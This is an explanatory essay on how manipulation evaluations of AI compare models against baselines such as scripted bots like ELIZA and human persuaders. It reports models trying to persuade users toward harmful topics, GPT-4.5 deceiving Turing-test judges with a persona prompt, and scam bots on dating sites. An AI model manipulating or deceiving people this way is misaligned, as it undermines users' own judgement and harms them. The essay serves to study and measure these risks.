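# Trivial-bot and human baselines in evaluations of AI manipulation

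## What a manipulation evaluation measures and what it is compared with

A manipulation evaluation tests whether an AI system can change what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement. Some companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, run these tests before they release a new model, and outside researchers run them too. In a typical design, volunteers talk to a model instructed to persuade them to adopt a view or take an action, and the researchers count how many do.

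Suppose that 24% of the volunteers do what the model asks. On its own, this figure means very little, because it doesn't show how many would have complied with a fixed script that sent everyone the same messages. If nearly as many would have, the result mostly reflects the volunteers rather than the model, but if hardly any would have, the model has an ability that simple software lacks. The condition with which researchers compare a model's effect is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline largely determines what the 24% shows about the model.

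Regulators now rely on tests of this kind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University; the other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, found measurable changes of belief in experiments but little evidence so far that AI-generated content manipulates people at scale, according to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Assessments of the risk therefore depend mainly on experiments.

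### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper treats coercion, exploitation and persuasion as forms of influence. Coercion uses threats or incentives that a person cannot realistically refuse, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is an attempt to shape a person's beliefs or actions, by fair or unfair means, in a way the person could resist, at least in theory.

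Rational persuasion is the fair kind: it offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI system's output manipulative when it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
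3. It is likely to damage the person's own decision-making.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that supplies facts to help someone make a good decision about their health with one that uses fear to push them into a bad decision.

Deception means instilling false beliefs, and El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. A message can manipulate without deceiving. For example, someone skilfully made to feel guilty may give money without believing anything false.

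Fair and unfair persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same conversation. If the client then exercises more, it is hard to tell whether the evidence or the shaming caused the change. An experiment that records only changes of mind has the same problem. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) calls its main outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoids the word "manipulative".

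There is also a dispute about whether manipulation must be intentional. Some philosophers hold that it must. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Its example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that convinced one of the company's engineers, Blake Lemoine, that it was sentient, although Google had no such aim. The dispute matters for baselines because a fixed script has no intentions. If manipulation required the speaker to have them, no script could manipulate anyone, and the comparison would fail by definition. The three conditions above, which El-Sayed and colleagues wrote for AI output, avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether a language model generated a sentence or a programmer wrote it in advance.

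### Efficacy and propensity

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Process harm is the damage to a person's autonomy from having their reasoning undermined, even if nothing bad comes of it. On this account, manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, good arguments may convince somebody to give a child a nutritious meal that, unknown to them, the child is allergic to.

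Researchers use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they interact with the persuader. Efficacy is only a proxy because experiments cannot ethically cause participants serious harm.

A propensity test measures whether a model will try to persuade someone, whether or not it changes their mind. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built one that checks whether models will try to persuade a user of something dangerous, such as joining a terrorist group. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* showed that many leading models of the time would try. In August 2025, even the most cautious of them tried in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier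 LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 close to zero on such topics, while Google's Gemini had got worse. These results don't show how many users would have acted on the models' attempts.

Measures of process harm and outcome harm cannot replace each other, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their success. El-Sayed and colleagues had reasonably expected process harm to lead to outcome harm, since people whose biases someone has exploited are less able to choose well.

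The problem with the 24% figure concerns efficacy. A script's propensity is whatever its author wrote into it, so comparing a model with a script on propensity reveals little. The comparison matters a great deal for efficacy, which depends on the audience as well as the persuader.

Studies mainly report differences in efficacy as percentage points (pp) or odds ratios. If 20% of people sign a petition after talking to a model and 10% sign after reading a leaflet, the difference is 10 pp. Studies also use pp for shifts on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. The odds ratio is the odds of signing in the model group (20/80 = 0.25) divided by the odds in the leaflet group (10/90 ≈ 0.11), which is 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

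### What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides

Developers test for manipulation as one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm and is usually run before release. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue for these evaluations and say the results should inform whether a developer continues training a model, whether and how it releases the model, what it tells outsiders, and how well it guards the model against theft. They distinguish what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and list persuasion and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities. Their description includes the ability to get people to do things that "they would not otherwise do".

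The word "otherwise" implies a comparison but leaves open what the comparison is with. So does the similar phrase "would not have otherwise taken", which describes a person's decision in the European Commission's proposal for its AI law and which El-Sayed and colleagues quote. The comparison could be with a person whom nobody approaches, or with a person who meets an ordinary confidence trickster instead. The same model can get very different results depending on which comparison an evaluation uses.

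Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more definite about how evaluation results are used. Google runs "early warning" evaluations and sets an alert threshold for each dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches a threshold, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level and plan a response, usually extra safeguards. If the model reaches that level, Google releases it externally only after a governance body accepts the remaining risk. A model that reaches none of the dangerous levels counts as an acceptable risk.

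Google still labels harmful manipulation exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as "relative to a baseline without generative AI". That baseline still includes scam scripts, leaflets and call centres. Taken literally, the level concerns marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools and human labour.

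Under a different rule of thumb, proposed by Shevlane and colleagues, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues its own harmful ends. This test requires no baseline. A model might be capable of running a ruinous fraud but add little to what fraudsters can already do, so it would count as highly dangerous under this standard but not under the other.

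### Seven comparisons

The possible baselines run from no persuader at all to a highly skilled one.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. No contact | How many people would have believed or done this if nobody had approached them? |
| 2. Neutral chat | Does the attempt to persuade have an effect beyond that of chatting about some other subject? |
| 3. Fixed text | Does a conversation with the model move people further than a page that makes the same case? |
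| 4. Scripted bot | Does the model's ability to understand and adapt add anything to a program that sends prepared replies? |
| 5. Older or smaller model | Does the new model influence people more than models already in use? |
| 6. Ordinary person | Does the model do better than a member of the public with the same task? |
| 7. Trained professional | Does the model do better than the people whom a well-funded manipulator would hire? |

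Neutral chat is an active control, in which people do something similar to the real task without any attempt to persuade them. Comparing results with this group, rather than with a no-contact group, removes the effects of novelty and of spending ten minutes in conversation.

The scripted bot supplies the trivial-bot baseline, which is the effect of a simple program, such as a keyword matcher or a fixed script, with the same goal and the same kind of audience as the model. This baseline also measures baseline susceptibility, or how readily people yield to influence that needs no advanced AI. The last two rows are human baselines. They are informative only if the researchers state the persuaders' skill, pay and preparation, because a human persuader could be a bored crowd-worker on a flat fee or a salesman on commission.

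This order follows the persuader's sophistication, but a more sophisticated persuader does not always have a larger effect. A well-written page can be more persuasive than a clumsy bot. Fixed texts can also differ in how persuasive they are. Akbulut and colleagues suspected that unusually effective information cards in their comparison group partly explained why their model did worse on health than on other subjects.

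One baseline cannot substitute for another. A model that is far more effective than no contact may be only as effective as a leaflet, and a model that is less effective than a professional may still be a concern if it costs a thousandth as much. The right baseline depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. For example, a developer that wants to know whether a release changes what a scammer can do learns little from a no-contact group, because scammers would contact people even without the model.

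### The argument for a baseline

The case for including simple programs and people among these comparisons has three premises.

1. Simple systems already influence people.
2. A raw score therefore mixes human susceptibility with the model's ability.
3. Only a comparison separates the two.

It follows that a raw score, however high, does not show how much danger a new model adds.

A report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is a clear example of results that mix the persuader's skill with the audience's susceptibility. Ten models tried to reverse the opinion of another model that played a voter, and no people were in the audience. The persuaders succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts, with any shift in the intended direction counted as success. The experiment had no scripted or human persuader for comparison. Liu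 and colleagues concluded from the high rates that the persuaders were highly effective and that models as an audience are "easily influenced". Both may well be true, but it is impossible to tell from the rates how much each contributed.

They then trained some target models to resist persuasion and exposed them to a set of eight persuaders. With one of these targets, Qwen-2.5-32b, the average shift in opinion fell from 3.29 to 1.68 on the study's scale. The persuaders were the same, so the drop came from the change in the target.

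The ranking of the eight persuaders also changed. Claude-4-sonnet moved the original target the most but came seventh against the trained one, while o4-mini rose from sixth to first. Some of the gaps are small and the report gives no margins of error for them, so the exact ranks matter less than the overall change in order.

People also differ in how open they are to persuasion, so the score depends partly on who volunteers. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message among the factors that affect this openness.

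The first premise is empirical, and it can be false for a particular request. Many people may click a link because a script told them to, but perhaps none would hand over their savings. If no one complies with the script, nothing needs to be subtracted from the model's raw score, but evaluators have to run the script to find that out.

The second premise follows from the first only if the simple system worked on the same kind of people and asked for the same kind of thing. Susceptibility might account for nearly all of the 24% or only a small part of it, and that share also has to be measured.

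The third premise is partly arithmetic, because one number cannot determine two unknown quantities. The rest is empirical and is probably the weakest point in the argument. A comparison isolates the model's contribution only if the persuader is the sole difference between the two groups. If volunteers can tell that they are talking to the trivial bot and stop paying attention, the model will look better than it is. The reshuffled ranking also suggests that susceptibility and ability do not simply add up, so a gap measured on one audience may shrink or reverse on another. The quality of the baseline matters just as much, because a developer who writes a weak script will report a larger added effect for the same model than one who writes a good script.

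## Why very simple programs can influence people

Arguments that simple systems already influence people usually start with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. Many accounts call it the first chatbot. ELIZA applies a list of rules about words and has no representation of what most of them mean, but some users confided in it and some took it for a person. Researchers still use it as a trivial-bot baseline, so its design and the quality of the evidence about its users both matter.

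### How ELIZA produces a reply

Weizenbaum (1966) published the whole method behind ELIZA, partly so that the program would no longer seem magical. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a reply on the same machine. ELIZA only transformed sentences, using keywords and stock phrases from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who gives little advice and mostly turns patients' statements back to them.

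Weizenbaum explained the principle by imagining a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". To seem sympathetic, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The foreigner can respond in the same way to any sentence that begins with "I am", without understanding the rest.

ELIZA applies this trick mechanically. Readers can use the script printed in Weizenbaum's paper to trace how the program handles "My mother takes care of me", a sentence from his sample conversation.

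1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. It replaces "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", which gives "your mother takes care of you".
2. It selects the keyword with the highest rank. "My" has rank 2, and no other word in the sentence has rules of its own, so the program uses the rules for "my".
3. It tries the templates listed under that keyword until one fits. This step is called decomposition. The first template is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY for any word that the script labels as a relative. It splits the sentence into five parts: nothing, "your", nothing, "mother" and "takes care of you".
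4. It builds a reply with a reassembly rule, which combines a stock phrase with some of the numbered parts. The rule here is "who else in your family" followed by part 5, so the program prints "Who else in your family takes care of you".

Each template has several reassembly rules, and the program works through them in turn to avoid repeating itself. The user in the sample conversation mentions a parent in four sentences that fit this template. The program produces its four replies by applying the template's four rules in the order the script lists them, though the replies read like questions from a therapist who is becoming more curious.

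When a sentence contains several keywords, the program responds to the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so the program may ask who in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum gave "everybody" the higher rank because people who use such words often have one specific person in mind. He conceded that the script therefore contains some knowledge of the world. He wrote that knowledge into the rules before any conversation began. Any scripted baseline works the same way, so its strength depends on how well its author understands people.

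If a sentence contains no keyword, the program can print a phrase that fits almost anything, such as "Please go on", or return to something the user said earlier. Near the end of the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had stored an earlier sentence containing "my" and, because it found no keyword in "Bullies", printed that sentence again after a stock opening. Theimplied connection looks like an insight into her relationships.

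Some historians argue that ELIZA was more than a parlour trick. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation with a machine. In the introduction to their book *Inventing ELIZA*, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) describe a sophisticated design that most accounts overlook. They may well be right about the software and its purpose, but the replies that impressed DOCTOR's users came from the rules described above.

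Experimenters who use "ELIZA" today rarely run Weizenbaum's own program. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that his source code was missing until 2021, when Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found it among his papers at MIT. By then many imitations were circulating, so two studies that name ELIZA as their baseline may have used somewhat different programs.

### How much is known about ELIZA's users

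Weizenbaum's 1966 paper contains one sentence about users who mistook ELIZA for a person. He wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it was not human. He did not report how many people had tried the program, how many he had to convince, or what they had heard about it beforehand.

In the most famous story about ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary typed a few sentences to the program and then asked him to leave the room. She had watched him work on it for months and knew that it was a machine. In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. In 2022, commentators applied the term to Blake Lemoine's belief that Google's LaMDA was sentient.

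The details of the story vary. In the 1967 version, which Berry and Ciston (2024) quote, the secretary asked for permission to use the program. In a recording played on the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says he invited her to his office and sat her down at the keyboard. Berry and Ciston's research team discussed whether she was fictional or a composite of several users, but later became fairly sure they had identified her.

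The sample conversation is not a plain transcript either. The user hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965, but with her mother in the 1966 paper. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations and tidied up the result. The archive supports this view, since it holds many conversations that he edited by hand.

Even if the secretary's request happened as Weizenbaum told it, it doesn't show that she was deluded. People may want privacy when they write in a diary without thinking that the diary understands them. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar possibility, that ELIZA appealed to people partly because talking to a machine felt private. The anecdotes are good evidence that a rule-based program could engage some people and lead them to disclose personal matters, but they can't provide a baseline because they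 don't show how common this was.

### What the listener contributes

Weizenbaum had a convincing explanation of why a program as simple as ELIZA could influence people. If a patient tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum gave the program the role of a therapist because a therapist is one of the few people who can appear to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. The user supplies the purpose, the background knowledge and the insight, and then credits the program with them.

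He also thought this generosity had limits. A speaker will explain away a few odd replies, and may even think more highly of a partner whose remarks are hard to interpret, but if the explanations become too strained, the whole impression can collapse at once.

A few years before ELIZA, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel tested an even simpler way of producing replies. He described the experiment in a 1959 conference paper, which appeared in full sixty years later as *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019). Ten undergraduates volunteered, believing it was research into new ways of giving personal advice. Each student described a serious problem to a "counsellor" in the next room and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The counsellor was an experimenter, and a table of random numbers had fixed every answer in advance. After each answer, the student unplugged the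 connection to the other room and recorded a comment.

All ten students completed the exchange without difficulty and afterwards spoke of the advice they had received. One, who was Jewish, asked whether he should keep seeing a girlfriend of another faith. Another asked whether he should give up physics. Garfinkel printed both sessions in full. The first nine yes-or-no answers are the same in each, and each student took them as guidance about his own life.

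The students worked hard to make sense of the counsellor's answers. If an answer contradicted an earlier one, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had changed his mind. Sometimes they decided that they had asked the wrong question. The first student explained a surprising answer by supposing that the counsellor did not know what the student's father was like, but he said at the end that the counsellor had been completely aware of the situation. He also said, "I heard what I wanted to hear in most of the situations".

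That remark fits another of Garfinkel's findings. Some students suspected a trick, but they usually stopped suspecting one if the answers made sense to them, and they were least likely to stay suspicious if the answers agreed with what they already thought and preferred. Random advice may have been most convincing when it supported what they were already inclined to do.

The experiment is limited as a baseline. It had only ten participants and no comparison group, and its findings are descriptions rather than measurements. The students also believed they were talking to a student counsellor in training. The experiment shows that a message with no content can pass for personal advice when it comes from a credible source, but it doesn't show that this would have worked as well if the students had known they were talking to a machine.

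Garfinkel later worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and disagreed with the view that its users were deluded. As Eisenmann and colleagues reconstruct his position, people in any conversation assume that the other party is competent and follows the same rules until something proves otherwise, and they repair misunderstandings as they go. Because ELIZA does none of this, its users do more of it, and the extra effort can leave them more satisfied with the conversation. The 1959 experiment cannot confirm that the extra effort increases satisfaction, because no student talked to a real counsellor for comparison.

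If the ELIZA effect is a mistake about what computers can do, people should grow out of it as they learn how programs work. If it comes from ordinary conversational habits, that knowledge may offer little protection, because people need those habits to converse. The secretary knew what the program was, so her case supports Garfinkel's view, though it is weak evidence.

### Personality sketches and flattery

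Psychologists have measured related effects. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each a sketch that supposedly described their result. All the sketches were the same, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. The students rated the accuracy of their sketch at an average of about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

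The statements worked because they were true of nearly everyone, or vague enough for readers to find an example in their own lives. Other researchers have reproduced the result many times, although people tend to accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. A fixed text can therefore feel personal even if its writer knew nothing about the reader. In an evaluation of a language model, a participant who says that a chatbot "understood me" may be describing an effect that a printed page could have produced.

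The students in Forer's classroom thought the sketch came from their test answers. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested whether praise still works when people know it has no basis. They had 41 people work with a computer on a guessing game. One group heard that the computer's praise reflected the quality of their work. A second group was also praised, but learned beforehand that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. A third group got neutral feedback.

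The people in the second group responded much like those who thought they had earned their praise. Compared with the neutral group, they felt better, rated their own performance more highly and had a better opinion of the computer. The program only had to print compliments, which required no intelligence.

Later work has qualified the finding. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles repeated the design in 2004 with 158 students and found that flattery had an effect only on those with a lot of computer experience, which suggests that familiarity strengthens social responses to computers. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated a related experiment by Nass, on whether people are polite to a computer that asks them to evaluate it, and found no sign that they were. Her result suggests that such responses to desktop computers have worn off since the 1990s. Neither study settles the question, but together they make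 it risky to use a 1997 figure as the baseline for how susceptible people are today.

### ELIZA as a control in therapy trials

Clinical researchers have used ELIZA as a baseline, as a manipulation evaluation would. In a 2014 pilot trial, Gaffney and colleagues tested whether MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), a program that asks people questions about their problems, helps more than a simpler program does. They assigned 48 students to MYLO or ELIZA. Distress fell in both groups, but the MYLO users found their program more helpful and made more progress with their problem than the ELIZA users did.

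Bennion and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2020 with 112 older adults. The MYLO group rated their program as more helpful, were more willing to use it again, and reported less distress about their problem at follow-up. However, the two groups did not differ in whether they had resolved the problem.

Most of the drop in distress among MYLO's users in the 2014 session also occurred among ELIZA's users, so only the remaining difference can be attributed to MYLO. Without the ELIZA group, a comparison of each person's distress before and after the session would have made MYLO look very effective. Neither trial had a group that used no program, so the improvement among ELIZA's users may have come from the program's questions, from the effort of putting a problem into words, or from the passing of time.

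### ELIZA in the Turing tests

The longest series of results using ELIZA as a baseline comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. They run Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and decides whether the partner is a person. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to address whether machines could think. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, also describe it as a measure of deception, because the machine succeeds by giving the judge a false belief. In that sense, the test measures a machine's efficacy at producing one particular belief, that it is a person.

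The table shows how often judges took each kind of partner for human.

| Year and format | ELIZA | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner at a time | 27% | GPT-3.5: 14%; GPT-4 with its best prompt: 41% | 63% |
| 2024, one partner at a time | 22% | GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| 2025, a person and a machine side by side | 23% | GPT-4o without a persona: 21%; GPT-4.5 without a persona: 36%; GPT-4.5 with a persona: 73% | 77% against ELIZA; 27% against GPT-4.5 with a persona |

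The formats are not equivalent. In the first two studies, a judge could call every partner human or every partner a machine, so guessing had no fixed score. In the 2025 study, the judge had to choose which of two partners was human, so random guessing would pick each one 50% of the time. That study had 284 participants (126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers), who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes each.

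Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their 2025 design as a manipulation check, which is experimenters' term for a test that the set-up works and has nothing to do with manipulating anyone. A language model could score near 50% because the judges couldn't distinguish it from a person, or because they weren't trying. The judges picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were paying attention and could tell the difference when it was obvious. This makes GPT-4.5's score of 73% much more informative than it would be alone.

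In 2023, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did almost twice as well as the far more capable GPT-3.5. In 2025 it did about as well as GPT-4o. Jones and Bergen read the conversations and found some evidence that certain judges were gullible or inattentive. But many had chosen ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One thought that an AI would not be "so rude". After years of polite, wordy assistants, people no longer expected a machine to be as curt as ELIZA.

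ELIZA's score therefore depends on who is judging, so every evaluation needs to run its own baseline on its own participants. The rules of the DOCTOR script have not changed since 1966, when no judge had met a fluent chatbot, but a judge in 2025 had probably used one that week. The score also varied between groups in the same year, from 18% among the undergraduates to 27% among the online workers.

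The results also depended on the prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 received background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that it was human, and it scored 36%. Adding instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang raised its score to 73%. This gain of 37 pp was almost three times the 13 pp gap between ELIZA, a 1960s script, and GPT-4.5 without the persona, a leading model of early 2025.

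GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges. It led by about 9 percentage points among the undergraduates and 15 among the online workers, but each system played only 60 to 76 games per group, and samples that small can easily miss a real difference. A developer who tested only this version could still have reported that the model had no clear advantage over a trivial bot, even though the same model beat real people when given better instructions.

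Jones and Bergen see no real difference between crediting a model that was given a human-written persona prompt and crediting ELIZA, whose success also belongs partly to its programmers. For a safety evaluation they are surely right, because a person who wants to misuse a model can write a prompt too. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says he thinks the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. The same article reports that models could also pass in a further study with fifteen-minute conversations.

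### Seeming human, being liked and being obeyed

A program that seems human is not necessarily likeable, so we can't infer that people will do what it asks because they like it. Some judges took ELIZA for a person because it was unpleasant. A program can also appeal to people who know it is a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that she was typing to a machine and still wanted to be alone with it, and the participants who enjoyed Fogg and Nass's flattery never mistook the computer for a human being.

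These experiments largely did not test the second step. Forer asked his students whether a description was accurate, and Fogg and Nass asked people how they felt about themselves and the computer. The judges in the Turing tests only had to identify the human. Bergen warns that some people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers or votes. That is plausible, but nobody asked the judges for either, and a judge who believes a stranger is human may still refuse to tell the stranger anything.

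Garfinkel's experiment comes closest to advice that could change a decision. The physics student asked whether he should leave university and received a random yes. He then said it would be foolish to keep working for a degree. But he was already failing, disliked a course he needed to pass and hoped to become an inventor, which he thought didn't require a degree. Garfinkel revealed the deception afterwards and did not report whether any of the students had meant to act on the answers.

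Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA showed how easy it is to create an illusion of understanding, and "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". It is still uncertain whether seeming to understand people makes a program credible to them. To find out whether feeling understood makes people comply, someone has to build a simple program that asks people for something and count how many give it. Fraudsters built such a program, CyberLover, a flirting bot that collected personal details. Researchers have built rule-based chatbots that ask people to change their minds or behaviour, and have counted how many did.

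## Scam bots that worked without advanced AI

CyberLover was a Russian program that flirted with people in chat rooms. It is a famous early case, but the evidence that it worked is poor. According to its website in December 2007, it could chat up ten women at once and persuade them to hand over their phone numbers (Reuters, *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women*, 2007). Buyers could also set it to approach men, send people to a website or encourage them to top up mobile phone credit. Fried (2007), writing for CNET, added that it compiled a file on each person it met.

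Press reports repeated claims that CyberLover could form relationships with up to ten people in 30 minutes and that its victims could not tell it from a human. PC Tools, an Australian antivirus company, spread both claims in a press release, which InformationWeek published as *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'*. PC Tools credited the claims to the program's creators. Fried credited them to PC Tools, and the Washington State Office of the Attorney General then warned the public based on press reports. All of these warnings seem to go back to the seller's advertising. Both the seller and PC Tools stood to gain if people believed that the program worked.

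The seller denied that CyberLover was meant for identity fraud. An employee who gave his name as Alexander told Reuters that the program could find out only what a user was prepared to reveal. *Russian virus could infect the world* (Naughton, 2007) reports that the makers marketed it as a dating aid. It was not due to go on sale until about 15 February 2008, two months after the warnings, although PC Tools said it was already circulating in Russian chat forums. CyberLover shows that somebody expected automated flirtation to sell, but not how often it worked. None of these reports gives a number of victims or identifies anyone who lost money, and there seems to be no victim count elsewhere.

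### Ashley Madison's automated women

Much better records exist for Ashley Madison, a dating site for people who want affairs. In August 2015, hackers published customer data, company emails and source code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in December 2016.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the company's staff created fake member profiles, called "engager profiles", using photographs and personal details from real members who had not used their accounts for at least a year. There were 28,417 engager profiles in 2014, and all but three were female. The company used them to send winks, automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits. A man had to buy credits before he could write back, and a package cost between $60 and $290, as Salon (2015) reported.

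The messages were extremely simple. For Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*, Annalee Newitz found in the leaked code a list of opening lines that the program picked from at random, including "hi", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". If a man answered, the bot sent a prewritten sentence or two about wanting an affair. Even ELIZA could reuse a person's words in its replies, but none of the lines Newitz printed does this. Longer scripts may have existed outside the leaked code.

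The programmers took more care over appearances, randomising the bots' starting times so that the fake women would not all appear at once. The company also paid staff to write profiles and chat with men, and one part of the code seems to have passed customers who had bought a $250 "guaranteed affair" package to an outside partner, probably a real person.

The leaked database recorded mail from bots to 20 million of the site's 31 million men, and automated chats with about 11 million. Newitz first mistook these records for human activity, and corrected the error after two researchers worked out what the records measured. They show whom the bots contacted, but not who replied or paid.

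The payment figures come from leaked company emails. Uproxx's *Ashley Madison’s Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* reports that 59% of the men who bought credits did so after a bot contacted them, and another 21% did so to message a fake account. These two groups made up 80% of buyers, but the bots' success rate, meaning the share of contacted men who bought credits, could still be tiny.

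The 59% also needs a baseline. Bots wrote to about 65% of all the men on the site, so about 65% of buyers would have received a message even if the messages had no effect. The company may have counted more strictly, for instance by including only men who paid in order to answer a particular message. The 59% would then be stronger evidence that the messages led to purchases.

Uproxx reports that, according to another leaked email, monthly profits in Canada rose from $60,000 to $110,000 when the company activated its engagers. If nothing else changed, the bots added $50,000 a month, or about 45% of the new total. That is a large effect for a list of greetings, but much smaller than one would infer from the 80% figure. The comparison covers only one country before and after the change, so an advertising campaign at the same time could explain part of the rise.

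The company behind Ashley Madison confirmed that the bots existed after an audit by Ernst & Young, Morris (2016) reported in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them*. The company neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, according to Fortune (2016).

How much the bots earned is far less certain. The FTC estimated the site's US revenue at $47.4 million in 2015, but the company said it had stopped using engager profiles in August 2014. The company told Fortune (2015) that 70% of its revenue came from repeat purchases, which it took as proof of happy customers. If that figure is right, first purchases brought in about 30% of revenue. The 80% of first purchases linked to bots would then account for roughly a quarter of revenue, assuming they were of average size. Bots may also have prompted some of the repeat purchases.

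### Messages from fraudulent accounts on Match.com

The company behind Ashley Madison ran the fake accounts itself. The FTC alleged in 2019 that Match Group had instead used other people's fraud to sell subscriptions to its dating site Match.com. Members with free accounts could not read the messages they received. When someone wrote to them, Match automatically sent a notice such as "He just emailed you!" and invited them to subscribe.

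According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), many of these messages came from accounts that Match had already flagged as probably fraudulent. Match withheld these messages from paying subscribers until it had checked the sender, but delivered them to people with free accounts. It later confirmed that about 88% of the accounts whose messages it had withheld were fraudulent.

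Between June 2016 and early May 2018, about 2.25 million people with free accounts received about 4 million messages that Match would have withheld from subscribers. More than 250,000 of them, or about 11%, subscribed within 24 hours. Subscribers who responded to notices of such messages often paid more than $100, the FTC wrote on its business blog. Match counted 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of a notice about any kind of fraudulent contact.

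Unlike the Ashley Madison figures, the 11% is a response rate, because the FTC gives the number of people contacted. But the complaint gives no baselines to compare it with. Some of these people would have subscribed that day anyway, and a notice about a genuine message might have persuaded just as many.

The scammers' skill probably had little to do with the 11%. People had to pay before they could read the message, so they decided based only on a standard notice from Match and the belief that somebody was interested. Their decision would have been the same whether a person, a script or a language model had written the message.

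Match Group disputed the allegations in *Match Responds to FTC lawsuit* (2019), calling the FTC's figures "consciously misleading". It also said that most flagged users were spammers, bots and people with something to sell, not romance scammers, and that the fraud rate for emails had been 1% or less since 2013, according to Next TV's *FTC Sues Match.com*. Neither side reported how many senders were bots.

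No court decided who was right about the messages. According to the docket on PacerMonitor, a judge dismissed two of the FTC's five counts in March 2022, ruling that Match had immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Match agreed in 2025 to pay $14 million, but the terms the FTC announced concern guarantees, account lock-outs and cancellations.

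### An experiment with fake friends on Facebook

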